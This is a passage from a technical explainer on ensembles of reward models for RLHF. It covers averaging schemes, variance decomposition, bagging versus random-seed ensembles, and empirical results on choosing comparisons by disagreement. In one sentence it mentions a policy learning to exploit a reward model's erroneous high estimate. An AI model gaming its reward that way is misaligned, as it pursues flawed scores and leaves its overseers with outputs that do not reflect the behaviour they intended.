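| Mean of raw rewards | A, 73% | B (27% for A) |
| Mean of normalised rewards | A | A, if the third member has a fivefold scale |
| Mean of probabilities | A, 70% | B, barely (49% for A) |
| Vote | A, 3 to 0 | A, 2 to 1 |

Normalised rewards have no percentages because they are measured in standard deviations, so the logistic function no longer converts them directly into probabilities.

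Averaged probabilities have a drawback when it comes to training a policy. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), which averages predicted win rates over many prompts, points out that the average no longer follows a simple logistic model, and fits a new Bradley-Terry model to approximate it. The same is true of an average over members. In general, no set of scores reproduces the averaged probabilities, and they can even go round in a circle:

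| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a majority vote of the three models, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Averaging the models' probabilities gives the same cycle, with each winner preferred at 53%. Reinforcement learning needs one number per behaviour, which neither method provides here. The mean reward does provide one, and it is the same for all three behaviours.

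Measuring every response against a fixed reference would break the circle. Each response's score would be the average probability, over the members, that it beats the reference. Since no probability exceeds 1, this limits how much one member can contribute, while an averaged reward has no such limit. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat a reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With λ = 1, training on the raw reward makes the second response ten times as likely relative to the first, although a person would see little difference and the reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

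They also give an example with two reward models. One response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference under both models, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Summing the raw rewards produces a tie, but the averaged probabilities are 0.90 and 0.72. In this example, one model measures helpfulness and the other harmlessness, and a response should do well on both. Members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing, so it is more reasonable to let a high estimate make up for a low one, though this is risky if the high estimate is an error that the policy has learned to exploit.

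Having each member vote on whether a response beats the reference limits each member's influence most strictly, but three members can produce only four scores, from zero to three votes. Many responses would tie, and the policy would get no extra reward for improving a response that already wins all three votes. Predicted preferences are better suited to choosing which pairs to show people, because that requires only a measure of disagreement for each pair.

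## Why the average has less error

Averaging reduces error when the reward models make different mistakes, because one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Two short proofs show that the averaged model is never worse than its members are on average. They do not show that it beats a single reward model trained on all the triples, which depends on how much a trained model changes when its data changes slightly.

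### Disagreement and squared error

Suppose response A is truly 2 points better than response B, and three members put the difference at 1, 2.5 and 4. (Working with differences avoids the arbitrary constants in the scores.)

| | Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Member 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

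The mean estimate is 2.5, so its squared error is 0.25. That is exactly 1.75 − 1.5. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, show that the same subtraction works for any ensemble:

squared error of the mean = members' average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared difference between the members and their mean. The identity follows from writing each member's error as its difference from the mean plus the mean's own error. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The differences from the mean add up to zero, so the products cancel in the average over members, leaving the spread plus the mean's squared error.

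The spread cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error never exceeds the members' average squared error. The two are equal only when all members give the same number. An individual member can still be more accurate than the mean. If the true difference had been 1, the first member would have been right and the mean off by 1.5. Averaging is useful because nobody knows in advance which member will be most accurate on a given pair.

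The identity holds separately for every pair of behaviours, including responses the policy produces only late in training. Measuring the spread requires no labels, and Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the spread is a lower bound on the members' average squared error. A large spread therefore proves that some members are far off. The members may also all be wrong in the same direction, so a small spread does not prove that they are accurate. With estimates of 3, 4.5 and 6, the spread would still be 1.5, but the mean's squared error would be 6.25.

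The same identity holds for weighted averages if the weights are positive and add up to one. Krogh and Vedelsby use it to look for the best weights and find that a member can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the others, that it should get a weight of zero. Their method requires an estimate of each member's squared error, which comparisons do not provide, so equal weights are the natural default.

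### The same argument for predicted preferences

Since nobody observes the true reward, one would like a similar result for the loss on recorded answers. Let d be the estimated reward of A minus that of B. If the labeller chose A, the loss is

ln(1 + e^−d)

This curve falls more and more slowly as d grows. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points lies above the curve. The loss at the mean difference is therefore at most the mean of the members' losses, by Jensen's inequality.

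Suppose three members estimate differences d of 3, 1 and −1. If the labeller chose A, their losses are 0.05, 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.56. The mean difference is 1, with a loss of 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the members' average loss is 1.56 and the mean's loss is 1.31. The gain is about 0.25 in both cases because the loss for an answer of B is the loss for an answer of A plus d, which adds the same amount to the members' average loss and the mean's loss. The gain can therefore be computed without labels, just like the spread.

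For members that are close together, the gain is about

½ × P(1 − P) × spread of the differences

where P is the predicted chance that a person prefers A. At P = 0.5, this is an eighth of the spread. At P = 0.95, it is only about a fortieth. Averaging thus improves the loss most on pairs that the ensemble considers close.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, apply Jensen's inequality to classifiers that average probabilities instead of rewards. They also consider the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. For this score, the gain exactly equals the variance of the members' predictions, as in the identity for squared error.

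A lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy. In the earlier example with differences of +1, +1 and −5, suppose the labeller chose A. The mean's loss is 1.31, which is below the members' average loss of 1.88, as Jensen's inequality implies. But the mean wrongly predicts B, while two of the three members correctly predict A.

Voting can also reduce accuracy. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) considers a case with two possible answers, one of which is correct 90% of the time. If models trained on fresh datasets favour that answer 60% of the time, a single model is right in 58% of cases, and a vote among very many of them is right in 90%. But if the models favour that answer only 40% of the time, a single model is right in 42% of cases and the vote in 10%.

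Jensen's inequality does not always apply to the loss in the 2017 recipe. That loss allows for random answers, so it levels off at about 3 on a single triple and cannot be convex everywhere. With differences of +1, +1 and −5 and an answer of A, the members' average loss is 1.19, while the loss of their mean is 1.23. The inequality still holds whenever every member gives the recorded answer at least a 19% chance under the plain Bradley-Terry formula. It can fail only on pairs where some member is confidently wrong or the labeller made a mistake.

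### How much more members help

Both results describe members that have already been trained. To see what a larger ensemble would gain, suppose the whole project is repeated many times. Each time, people label a new dataset of the same size, and M members are trained on bootstrap resamples of it from new random starts. Every member estimates the difference in reward between the same two behaviours. Let s² be the variance of one member's estimate across repetitions, and c the correlation between the estimates of two members from the same repetition.

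The variance of a sum is the total of all variances and covariances. The M members contribute M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of c·s². Taking the mean divides the sum by M and its variance by M²:

variance of the mean = (M·s² + M(M − 1)·c·s²) / M²

= c·s² + (1 − c)·s²/M

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The table gives the variance of the mean as a fraction of s².

| Members | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
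|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited ensemble removes only a fifth of a member's variance. Whatever the correlation, three members achieve two thirds of the possible reduction, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. Breiman found similarly diminishing returns when he combined the votes of bagged decision trees to classify simulated waveforms. A single tree misclassified 29.1% of cases, ten trees 21.8%, 25 trees 19.4%, and 50 or 100 trees 19.3%.

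The correlation c arises because all members of one repetition learn from the same original dataset. If its triples happen to make long responses look better than they are, most resamples will do the same. The first term, c·s², is the variance due to the choice of dataset. The rest of s² comes from resampling and random starts. If the dataset contributes a variance of 3 and the other two sources together contribute 1, then s² = 4 and c = 0.75.

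Averaging enough members eliminates only the error that resampling and random starts introduced. Measuring the correlation between members on a fixed dataset can make it seem that averaging would eliminate all the error, because the members vary independently when only the resamples and random starts are redrawn.

The quantity c also differs from ρ, the correlation in the discussion of normalising. ρ compares two members' scores across many behaviours, and it can be high simply because both have learned the task, even though their errors on any particular pair may be nearly independent. One can compute ρ from a single ensemble, but estimating c requires several datasets, such as separate slices of a large one.

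O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, derives an exact identity that splits the variance of a random forest into two parts. One part comes from using a finite number of trees. The other comes from dependence between trees and remains however many trees there are, though it would disappear if their errors were independent. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, prove that with independent errors, a vote among classifiers that each beat random guessing approaches perfect accuracy as their number grows. They call this setting idealised and unrealistic.

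The formula also assumes that nobody used the scores to pick the pair. Training a policy on the averaged reward breaks this assumption, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### Compared with one model trained on everything

So far we have compared the mean only with individual ensemble members. The obvious alternative is a single reward model trained on all the triples, which takes less compute than a bagged ensemble and learns from more distinct triples than any of its members.

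Under the identity for squared error, leaving out data can raise or lower the ensemble's error. It makes each member less accurate, which raises the error, but it also makes the members disagree more, which lowers it. Krogh and Vedelsby conjectured that the disagreement could grow faster than the members' errors. They trained five small networks on 200 examples of a square wave and held out a different part of the data for each network. Holding out 40 examples gave the same ensemble error as holding out none. They add that holding out data could help or hurt in other set-ups.

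For a plain average, the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose people preferred A-like clips to B-like clips in 7 of 10 comparisons, and the model is just the share of wins, 0.7. One resample might give 0.6 and another 0.9, but each comparison appears once per resample on average, so the average share over all possible resamples is exactly 0.7. With unlimited members, bagging a sample mean therefore returns the original sample mean. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, note that the same is true of any linear predictor.

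The correlation formula gives the same result. Let v be the variance of the share of wins across fresh datasets. Resampling adds about the same amount again, so one member has a variance of about 2v. Half of this comes from the dataset, which all members share, so the correlation c between them is about 0.5. With unlimited members, the variance of the mean is about v, because averaging removes only the noise that resampling added. With three members, some of that noise remains and the variance is about 1.33v, which would be worse than not resampling.

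If each member of a more complicated ensemble also had twice the variance of a single model trained on all the data, doubling the entries in the table would give the ensemble's variance relative to that model. At c = 0.3, the mean of three members would have 1.07 times the single model's variance, the mean of five 0.88 times, and the mean of an unlimited number 0.60 times. Three members would have lower variance than the single model only if c were below 0.25, and five only if c were below 0.375.

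The factor of two is exact only for very large datasets and simple averages. It may well be smaller for neural networks, because a network trained on all the data also varies with its random initialization. Averaging several networks reduces that variation even if they are all trained on the same triples, so part of the benefit of a bagged ensemble may not come from resampling.

### When small changes in the data matter

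The argument for resampling starts from an ideal but impractical ensemble in which every member trains on a fresh dataset. Breiman proves that the average of such members never has a higher squared error than a typical member. Because each member trains on a full dataset, a typical member is a fair stand-in for the single model one would otherwise train. Bagging imitates this ensemble by resampling every member's dataset from the one that exists.

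Bootstrap resamples imitate fresh datasets imperfectly because they reflect the quirks of the original dataset. Bagging still helps when the fit is unstable. A small change in the data can then change the fit greatly, so there is a lot of variation to average out. When the fit is stable, even an average over fresh datasets would be close to a single fit, and an average over resamples is slightly worse than a single fit.

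Breiman's experiments include both unstable and stable methods. Regression trees are unstable because a few data points can decide a tree's first split, and every later split depends on it. Averaging 25 trees trained on bootstrap resamples, called bagging, cut the squared error by 21% to 46% on five datasets, including from 20.0 to 11.6 for Boston house prices. Nearest neighbour classification, which gives each case the label of the most similar known example, is stable. Bagging left its error rate the same to the last reported digit on six datasets. The nearest neighbour appears in 63% of resamples, so its label almost always wins the vote.

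He also varied stability within one method. In simulations with 60 data points and 30 candidate variables, he fitted linear regressions that used from one to all 30, adding the most useful remaining variable at each step. The shorter regressions are unstable because small changes in the data can change which variables are selected. Bagging improved many of them. A regression that uses every variable involves no selection and is fairly stable. In each of the three simulated settings, bagging increased the error once the number of variables passed a certain point.

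#### Hard decisions

Bühlmann and Yu explain much of this by showing what bagging does to a yes-or-no decision. A crude reward model might give apologies a weight of 1 if most of a certain set of triples favour the apologetic response, and 0 otherwise. If people are evenly split, half of all datasets will produce a weight of 1 and half a weight of 0, so the variance of the weight is 1/4.

With unlimited members, the averaged reward gives apologies a weight equal to the share of resamples in which the apologetic responses win. Across large fresh datasets, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Bagging cuts the variance to a third of that for a single model, which gives apologies a weight of either 0 or 1. The average weight is 1/2 in both cases.

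The reduction is greatest when the true value lies exactly at the threshold. Bagging reduces the mean squared error when the true value is up to about 2.3 standard errors away, and slightly increases it beyond that. Bühlmann and Yu find a similar pattern when a regression keeps a variable only if it passes a significance test at the 5% level. Bagging helps substantially when the true coefficient is between one and three standard errors from zero, but does a little harm when it is zero.

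Bagging helps less when a model's predictions change smoothly with the training data. One example is MARS, a regression method that fits bent lines and uses the data to decide where they bend. Moving a bend slightly changes the nearby predictions only slightly, so bagging makes almost no difference.

#### Bumps in the loss

Friedman and Hall (2007), in *On bagging and nonlinear estimation*, start from the loss a model minimises. In their simplified picture, the loss is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at the correct parameter value, plus bumps whose positions depend on the data. The bumps push the minimum away from the correct value, and each resample shifts them a little. If the bumps have the shape of a sine wave, averaging the loss over resamples reduces their push by the factor

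1 − ½ × variance of the bumps' positions across resamples

Averaging the fitted parameters, as bagging usually does, has much the same effect.

There is no general theorem that bagging reduces variance, because its effect depends on the shape of the bumps. A sine-like bump levels off and turns back near its centre, so pushes from different positions tend to cancel. If a bump keeps getting steeper, the pushes reinforce one another and bagging increases the variance. If the bumps are lopsided, bagging also adds a bias.

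Friedman and Hall tested the idea on regression trees with 50 final branches, averaging 50 trees per ensemble. The table shows how much this reduced squared error, which includes both variance and bias.

| True function | Data points | One tree | Bagged trees | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5,000 | 0.086 | 0.009 | 89% |
| One step up | 5,000 | 0.089 | 0.019 | 78% |
| One step up | 500 | 0.277 | 0.132 | 52% |
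| Linear | 5,000 | 0.290 | 0.087 | 70% |

These conditions favour averaging, because a constant needs no branches and a tree with 50 of them is mostly fitting noise. The researchers also trained each tree on a random half of the data, drawn without replacement, and the errors were nearly the same as with ordinary resamples. This supports the 0-or-2 weights that Gleave and Irving used for language reward models, at least as far as results from trees generalise.

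A neural reward model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, as in MARS, but small changes in the data can lead training to quite different parameters. Breiman counts neural networks among the unstable methods. But networks can also differ when trained on the same data, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, argue that bagging is better suited to methods with no randomness of their own.

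### Bias remains and can grow

Averaging reduces variance but not bias, which is a member's average error over the imagined repetitions with fresh datasets. If every member overrates A by 0.5 on average, perhaps because of a habit shared by all the labellers, so does their mean. Suppose each member has a variance of 1 and a bias of 0.5, which makes its expected squared error 1.25. With c = 0.3 and unlimited members, the variance falls to 0.3 but the squared bias stays at 0.25, so bias accounts for almost half of the remaining error of 0.55.

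Training on resamples can also change each member's bias. In Friedman and Hall's simulations, whether bias rose or fell depended on the true function. Smaller resamples increased bias when the function had a single step, which a tree can represent exactly. Bias fell when the function was linear, where a tree with 50 branches could only approximate the slope with a staircase. Smaller resamples made the staircases vary more, so their average was closer to a straight line.

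Resampling also adds a bias of its own whenever the fit is a curved function of the data, and the Bradley-Terry model is an example. Take the pair of clip types for which A won 7 of 10 comparisons. The best-fitting difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(7/3) = 0.85

Resamples with 9 wins and with 5 wins are equally far from the original count, but they do not affect the fit equally. Nine wins give a difference of 2.20, which is 1.35 higher. Five wins give 0, which is only 0.85 lower. Averaged over resamples, the difference comes out too high. The usual second-order approximation for this excess is half the curvature of the log-odds at 0.7, which is 9.07, times the variance of the resampled share of wins:

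½ × 9.07 × 0.021 = 0.095

The averaged difference is therefore about 0.1 above the original fit. Original fits are also too high on average, for the same reason. If the true share of wins is 0.7, fits to fresh sets of ten comparisons overshoot the true log-odds by about 0.1 on average, and resampling adds roughly the same amount again.

Chen and Hall (2003) show in *Effects of Bagging and Bias Correction on Estimators Defined by Estimating Equations* that bagging approximately doubles an estimator's bias in general. Their results cover maximum likelihood, the principle behind the cross-entropy loss. Friedman and Hall give the exact factor for the square of a sample mean, used to estimate the square of the true mean. With N data points, bagging multiplies the bias of this estimator by 2 − 1/N.

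With ten comparisons, the chance that a resample contains only wins is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and the chance that at least one member of an ensemble of three has such a resample is 8%. A larger difference always fits such a resample better, so the average over all resamples is infinite, which the approximation does not account for. Allowing for random answers does not prevent this, since a larger difference still brings the predicted probability closer to its ceiling of 95%. In practice, the L2 penalty or early stopping keeps the difference finite.

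Chen and Hall propose correcting the bias before bagging. A standard correction for log-odds adds half a win and half a loss. This turns 7 wins and 3 losses into 7.5 and 3.5, and lowers the fit from 0.85 to 0.76. A resample with only wins gives 3.0 instead of infinity. Averaging the corrected fits over all resamples gives 0.85, the same as the uncorrected fit to the original data, so bagging no longer raises the estimate above that value. An L2 penalty also pulls large differences towards zero, though people don't normally choose its strength to correct this bias.

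Some of the added bias is harmless to a policy, because normalising the members removes any scaling that all differences share. By the same approximation, resampling adds 0.04 to the fitted difference of 0.41 for 6 wins in 10 and 0.10 to the 0.85 for 7 wins, so both grow by about a tenth. But for 9 wins in 10, it adds 0.44 to a difference of 2.20, or about a fifth. Even after normalising, the averaged reward will tend to exaggerate the differences between behaviours that people almost always rank the same way.

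## Resampling compared with different random starts

Neural networks trained on the same triples can learn different reward functions because each starts from its own random parameters and goes through the triples in its own order. A seed ensemble relies on these differences alone. Resampling makes the members differ more, but each member learns from only about 63% of the distinct triples.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the purpose of the ensemble, because resampling could help with one use and not another. Training a policy on the averaged reward requires an accurate mean, while choosing which pairs to show people requires members that disagree where the mean is likely to be wrong.

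### What a seed ensemble leaves in place

Let D be the part of a network's variance that comes from the dataset, and T the part that comes from its random start and the order of the data. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, point out that the mean of M networks trained on the same data has variance

D + T/M

This is the earlier correlation formula, with D for c·s² and T for (1 − c)·s². In the simple case of a plain average, resampling adds about D to each member's variance, so the mean of M resampled members has variance

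D + (D + T)/M

This is always D/M higher than for the seed ensemble, so bagging does better only if it reduces the formula's first term, D. It can do so when the fit is unstable, as with the yes-or-no decision whose variance fell to a third. But a seed ensemble may already smooth out some of that instability, because different random starts can decide a borderline case differently.

To measure the two parts, Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a random forest to a real dataset, treated the forest as the truth and generated new noisy targets from it. They kept the inputs the same, so D covers only the noise in the targets. The equivalent in reward learning would be asking people about the same pairs again. The first two columns of figures below are their estimates for three datasets, and the other two are calculated from the formulas.

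| Simulated dataset | D | T | Five members, same data | Five members, resampled (simple case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.91 | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| Concrete | 6.02 | 6.45 | 7.31 | 8.51 |
| Energy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A single network has variance D + T. Averaging five networks with different random starts removes between 41% and 50% of it, while averaging five trained on resamples would remove between 32% and 43%. The balance between D and T also depends on the amount of data. In simulations based on a large protein dataset, D was the larger part below about 5,000 examples. It then shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, more slowly than standard theory predicts. The robotics experiments used 700 labels, so averaging over random starts may leave most of the variance there.

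### Accuracy of the mean

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose paper made seed ensembles a standard method, trained every network on the whole dataset and recommended five networks by default. They also tried bagging, but it made performance worse. They attribute this to each network seeing fewer distinct examples when trained on a resample, while random starts already supply enough variety. Similarly, they note, other researchers had found bagging unnecessary for decision trees when the trees were grown with enough randomness.

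Sluijterman and colleagues simulated eight regression problems based on standard datasets and drew 100 new datasets for each. They compared a seed ensemble with a bagged ensemble, whose networks were trained on ordinary bootstrap resamples. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 units. The bagged ensemble had the higher error on all eight problems, by about 3% to nearly 40%. On the concrete data, its typical error was 12.5, compared with 10.4 for the seed ensemble.

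The researchers attribute this to the lost data, but that is probably not the whole explanation. The smallest increase was for Boston house prices, a dataset with about 500 examples, while two of the largest were for datasets with roughly 8,000 and 12,000 examples, where losing a third of the distinct examples should matter less. The direction of the result is consistent, but its size may depend partly on how these particular networks train on repeated examples.

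Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested the lost-data explanation. Even after they adjusted for the share of unique examples, bootstrap ensembles of deep networks had no advantage over simpler baselines. If lost data were the only problem, the extra variety from resampling should have given the ensembles an advantage after this adjustment.

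Losing distinct triples may hurt reward models less than the regression results suggest. Under the slow growth rule that Aouad and colleagues found, a model trained on 6,300 comparisons instead of 10,000 would lose only about 2.5% of the highest achievable true reward. However, the gain from extra variety could be equally small, and a seed ensemble avoids this loss.

### Quality of the disagreement

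A seed ensemble could have a better mean than a bootstrap ensemble, yet the disagreement between its members could still be a poor guide to its errors. The members all learn from the same labels, so their disagreement reflects randomness in training (T) but not in the data sample (D). *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) lists limited data, misspecified models and noisy optimisation as sources of uncertainty, and warns that an estimate may cover only some of them. In principle, resampling makes the disagreement also reflect the effect of limited data.

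In the simulations of Sluijterman and colleagues, bagging, which trains each ensemble member on a bootstrap resample, gave worse uncertainty estimates than different random starts. They used each ensemble's spread to construct intervals that should contain the true value 80% of the time. For each test input, they measured how often the intervals from the 100 repetitions contained the true value, then averaged the squared difference from 80% across inputs. A perfect method scores 0, and intervals that never contain the true value score 0.64. On the concrete data, the ensemble with different random starts scored 0.082 and the bagged ensemble scored 0.33. Bagging scored worse on all eight problems, and on Kin8nm it scored 0.62, so its intervals nearly always missed the true value.

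The inaccurate mean accounts for this, because a realistic spread is of little use around a mean that is far off. On Kin8nm, the intervals were on average 0.12 wide, so they reached 0.06 to either side of the mean. The bagged ensemble's error was 0.29, against 0.22 for the seed ensemble. The squares of these errors differ by 0.036, so the bagged mean was typically at least 0.19 away from the truth.

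#### Measuring the data's effect without resampling

Sluijterman and colleagues propose a way to include D without harming the mean. They train an ordinary seed ensemble on all the data and save a copy of each network after 70% of its training. They then train each copy for the remaining 30% on new targets, drawn at random from the original network's predictions and its estimate of the noise. The difference between the copy and the original measures how much the predictions depend on the labels. Starting late keeps the copy close to the original's solution, so the difference contains little of T. The copies are used only to measure the spread, so the mean of the original networks does not change.

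This method takes 30% more training time and twice as many network evaluations for each prediction that needs an interval. The score on the concrete data improved from 0.082 to 0.026, and the intervals were better than the seed ensemble's on seven of the eight problems. The method applies to regression, where each network predicts a value and a noise level. A version for preferences could draw new labels from each reward model's predicted probabilities. But a reward model that has memorised its triples predicts nearly every answer with confidence, so the new labels would hardly differ from the old ones and the estimate of D would be too small.

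The researchers also warn against trusting such intervals where there is little training data, as is the case for a reward model once the policy produces unfamiliar responses. Abe and colleagues similarly found that diversity among networks, by any measure, does little to help an ensemble detect inputs unlike its training data.

### Where resampling helps

In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) defend resampling for a particular purpose. They object that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles and low-noise problems, and judged predictions only one input at a time. Two ensembles can agree on each input separately but differ in their joint predictions about several inputs.

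Suppose two ensembles, each with two members, predict which response people will prefer in two almost identical pairs. In the first ensemble, both members give the first response in each pair a 50% chance. In the second, one member gives it 90% in both pairs and the other gives it 10% in both. Both ensembles average 50% for each pair, but the chance that the two answers agree is 50% under the first and 82% under the second, where one answer helps predict the other. This difference matters when choosing questions, but it doesn't affect the averaged reward, which uses only the mean for each response.

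Resampling can make reward models disagree where they should, on comparisons with contradictory labels. Suppose people preferred A-like clips in 55 of 100 comparisons with B-like clips, and C-like clips in all 100 comparisons with D-like clips. Resamples of the first group will typically contain between 50 and 60 wins for A, so models trained on them will disagree about how much better A is. Every resample of the second group contains only wins for C, so resampling doesn't create this disagreement there. If the models differ only in their random starts, they all train on the same 55 wins and 45 losses, so the labels don't cause them to disagree.

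Dwaracherla and colleagues compared three kinds of ensemble. In the first, the members differed only in their random starts. In the second, each member also had a prior function, a fixed random network whose output is added to the member's own. Training compensates for the prior function near the data, but the members still differ elsewhere. The third added resampling, with the same weights of 0 and 2 that Gleave and Irving used.

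#### When random starts make no difference

In linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, different random starts produce no disagreement because the loss has a single minimum, so every ensemble member ends at the same parameters. The same is true of reward models that keep a pretrained network frozen and train only a final linear layer with an L2 penalty. Such an ensemble needs another source of variety, such as resampling. Another option is to pull each member's parameters towards its own random starting point instead of towards zero, which in linear regression is equivalent to using a prior function.

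Pulling members towards different points does not adapt to the noise in the labels, and the paper proves a limit on what it can achieve. The measure is the KL divergence between the exact distribution of plausible parameters given the data and the distribution the ensemble produces. For an ensemble with prior functions, no resampling and the correct mean, this divergence is at least

½ × sum over directions of ln((1 + Nγ̄) / (1 + Nγ))

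where N is the number of data points, γ is the ratio of signal to noise in one direction of the input space, and γ̄ is its average over directions. If the ratio is the same everywhere, the bound is zero. With 100 data points and two directions with ratios of 1.9 and 0.1, it is 0.79. An ensemble that also adds suitable fresh noise to each member's targets can match the exact distribution, given unlimited members. The proof covers this kind of perturbation, not drawing examples with replacement.

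#### Results with neural networks

Their experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. On artificial classification problems, no ensemble was clearly better than a single network at individual predictions. Prior functions greatly improved joint predictions, and resampling added nothing when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem. Resampling did help when they used the same settings for all problems, so it may make an ensemble less sensitive to tuning. When they flipped 25% of the labels in one class and none in the other, resampling improved joint predictions even with tuning, but it still did not significantly improve individual predictions.

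On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ensembles of ten models gained nothing from resampling when the labels were clean. Training each member on a random half of the data made both joint and individual predictions worse. When the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes, training each member on 75% or 90% of the data clearly improved joint predictions, and using 90% also improved individual predictions.

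These successful settings changed the training data much less than a bootstrap does. When a member keeps 90% of the examples, the example weights, scaled to average 1, have a variance of 1/9, compared with 1 for the bootstrap. In a small ensemble, neural networks seem to lose too much from full resampling.

The researchers also tested decisions directly, using a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among four actions whose payoffs were noisy to different degrees. At each step, the agent drew one ensemble member at random and took the action that member rated best. Prior functions led to far better choices than random starts alone, and adding resampling improved the choices further. The ensembles consisted of linear models and had unlimited members, so the result favours resampling more than a test with a few large networks would.

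### A test on language reward models

By this argument, preference data should suit resampling, because the noise differs greatly between pairs. People nearly always agree that a coherent summary beats a garbled one, but they may split evenly between two good ones. Gleave and Irving tested resampling on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, setting aside 50,719 comparisons for testing. They also used 2,284 comparisons of news summaries to test the models on unfamiliar text.

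Each ensemble member started as a copy of a pretrained language model with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Its last layer was replaced with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward, and the whole network was then trained on the comparisons. Members of the same ensemble therefore differed in their last layer's starting point and in their random half of the data, but shared the rest of their starting parameters.

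#### Choosing questions by disagreement

The researchers first checked whether the ensemble could save labels. At each step, the 417-million-parameter model received 16 random comparisons and chose one for labelling, up to a total of 4,096. They compared four ways of choosing:

- at random
- the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%
- the pair that a randomly picked member rated highest
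- the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most

None was significantly more accurate than random choice on the test comparisons, across five training runs each. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on the news summaries.

Christiano and colleagues had reported better results from choosing comparisons by disagreement. Gleave and Irving count it as helping in around three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks. Those experiments trained small networks from scratch and could generate new clips to compare. In Gleave and Irving's experiments with summaries, the algorithm had to choose from existing pairs, and they caution that their results may therefore understate what active choice can achieve.

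#### Does disagreement predict error?

Human labels alone cannot show whether an ensemble's disagreement is a good guide to its error, because a wrong prediction may reflect either a poor model or an unusual answer from a labeller. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and used it in place of the labellers. They sampled new labels from its predicted probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of them. Since they now knew the correct probability for every pair, they could calculate each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the correct one.

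They then ranked the pairs by error and by disagreement. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, the pair with more disagreement would have the larger error in about 62% of random comparisons between two pairs, compared with 58% for three members and 50% for guessing.

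Resampling made little difference to how well disagreement among the reward models predicted error. For the smallest language model, the correlations were generally higher with resampling than without it, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and the two larger models gave similar results. A large benefit from resampling is therefore unlikely in this setting, though the intervals are wide enough to allow a small one. The number of ensemble members mattered more, and larger language models also gave somewhat better correlations. The comparison did not cover the accuracy of the averaged reward.

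The averaged predictions were well calibrated. When the ensemble predicted a 70% preference for a summary, people chose that summary in about 70% of cases. A well-calibrated ensemble can still give poor information about its errors. The pairs it puts at 70% may include some that should be at 95% and others that should be at 50%, with nothing in its output to distinguish them.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with few labels because it stays close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Resampling the comparisons changes only the fine-tuning data, so it cannot remove what the members share from pretraining. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that ensembles of thousands might give adequate estimates, and suggest ways to approximate them that take less compute, such as training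 only a small part of each member. They studied only one task, and results might differ for dialogue or coding.

### Newer ensembles

Recent work on choosing comparisons often avoids training several complete language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) puts an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model. The mean of their outputs is the predicted reward, and the standard deviation measures uncertainty. The language model processes each response only once, and every small network can then score it with little computation. But all the small networks depend on the same features, so their predictions can differ only in how they use those features.

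The researchers generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models and used the ensemble to choose two of the responses. Another language model judged which was better. To evaluate the resulting datasets, they trained a new chat model and a new reward model on each one. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on four chat benchmarks and one reward-model benchmark.

| Method of choosing pairs | Chat model | Reward model |
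|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: greatest uncertainty about the preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS: a probably good response against a probably bad one | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for chat models and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, choosing by uncertainty alone was significantly worse than choosing at random for the chat model and not significantly better for the reward model. This agrees with Gleave and Irving's result. The successful methods selected for large differences in quality between responses, which give a clearer training signal than a comparison of two good responses.

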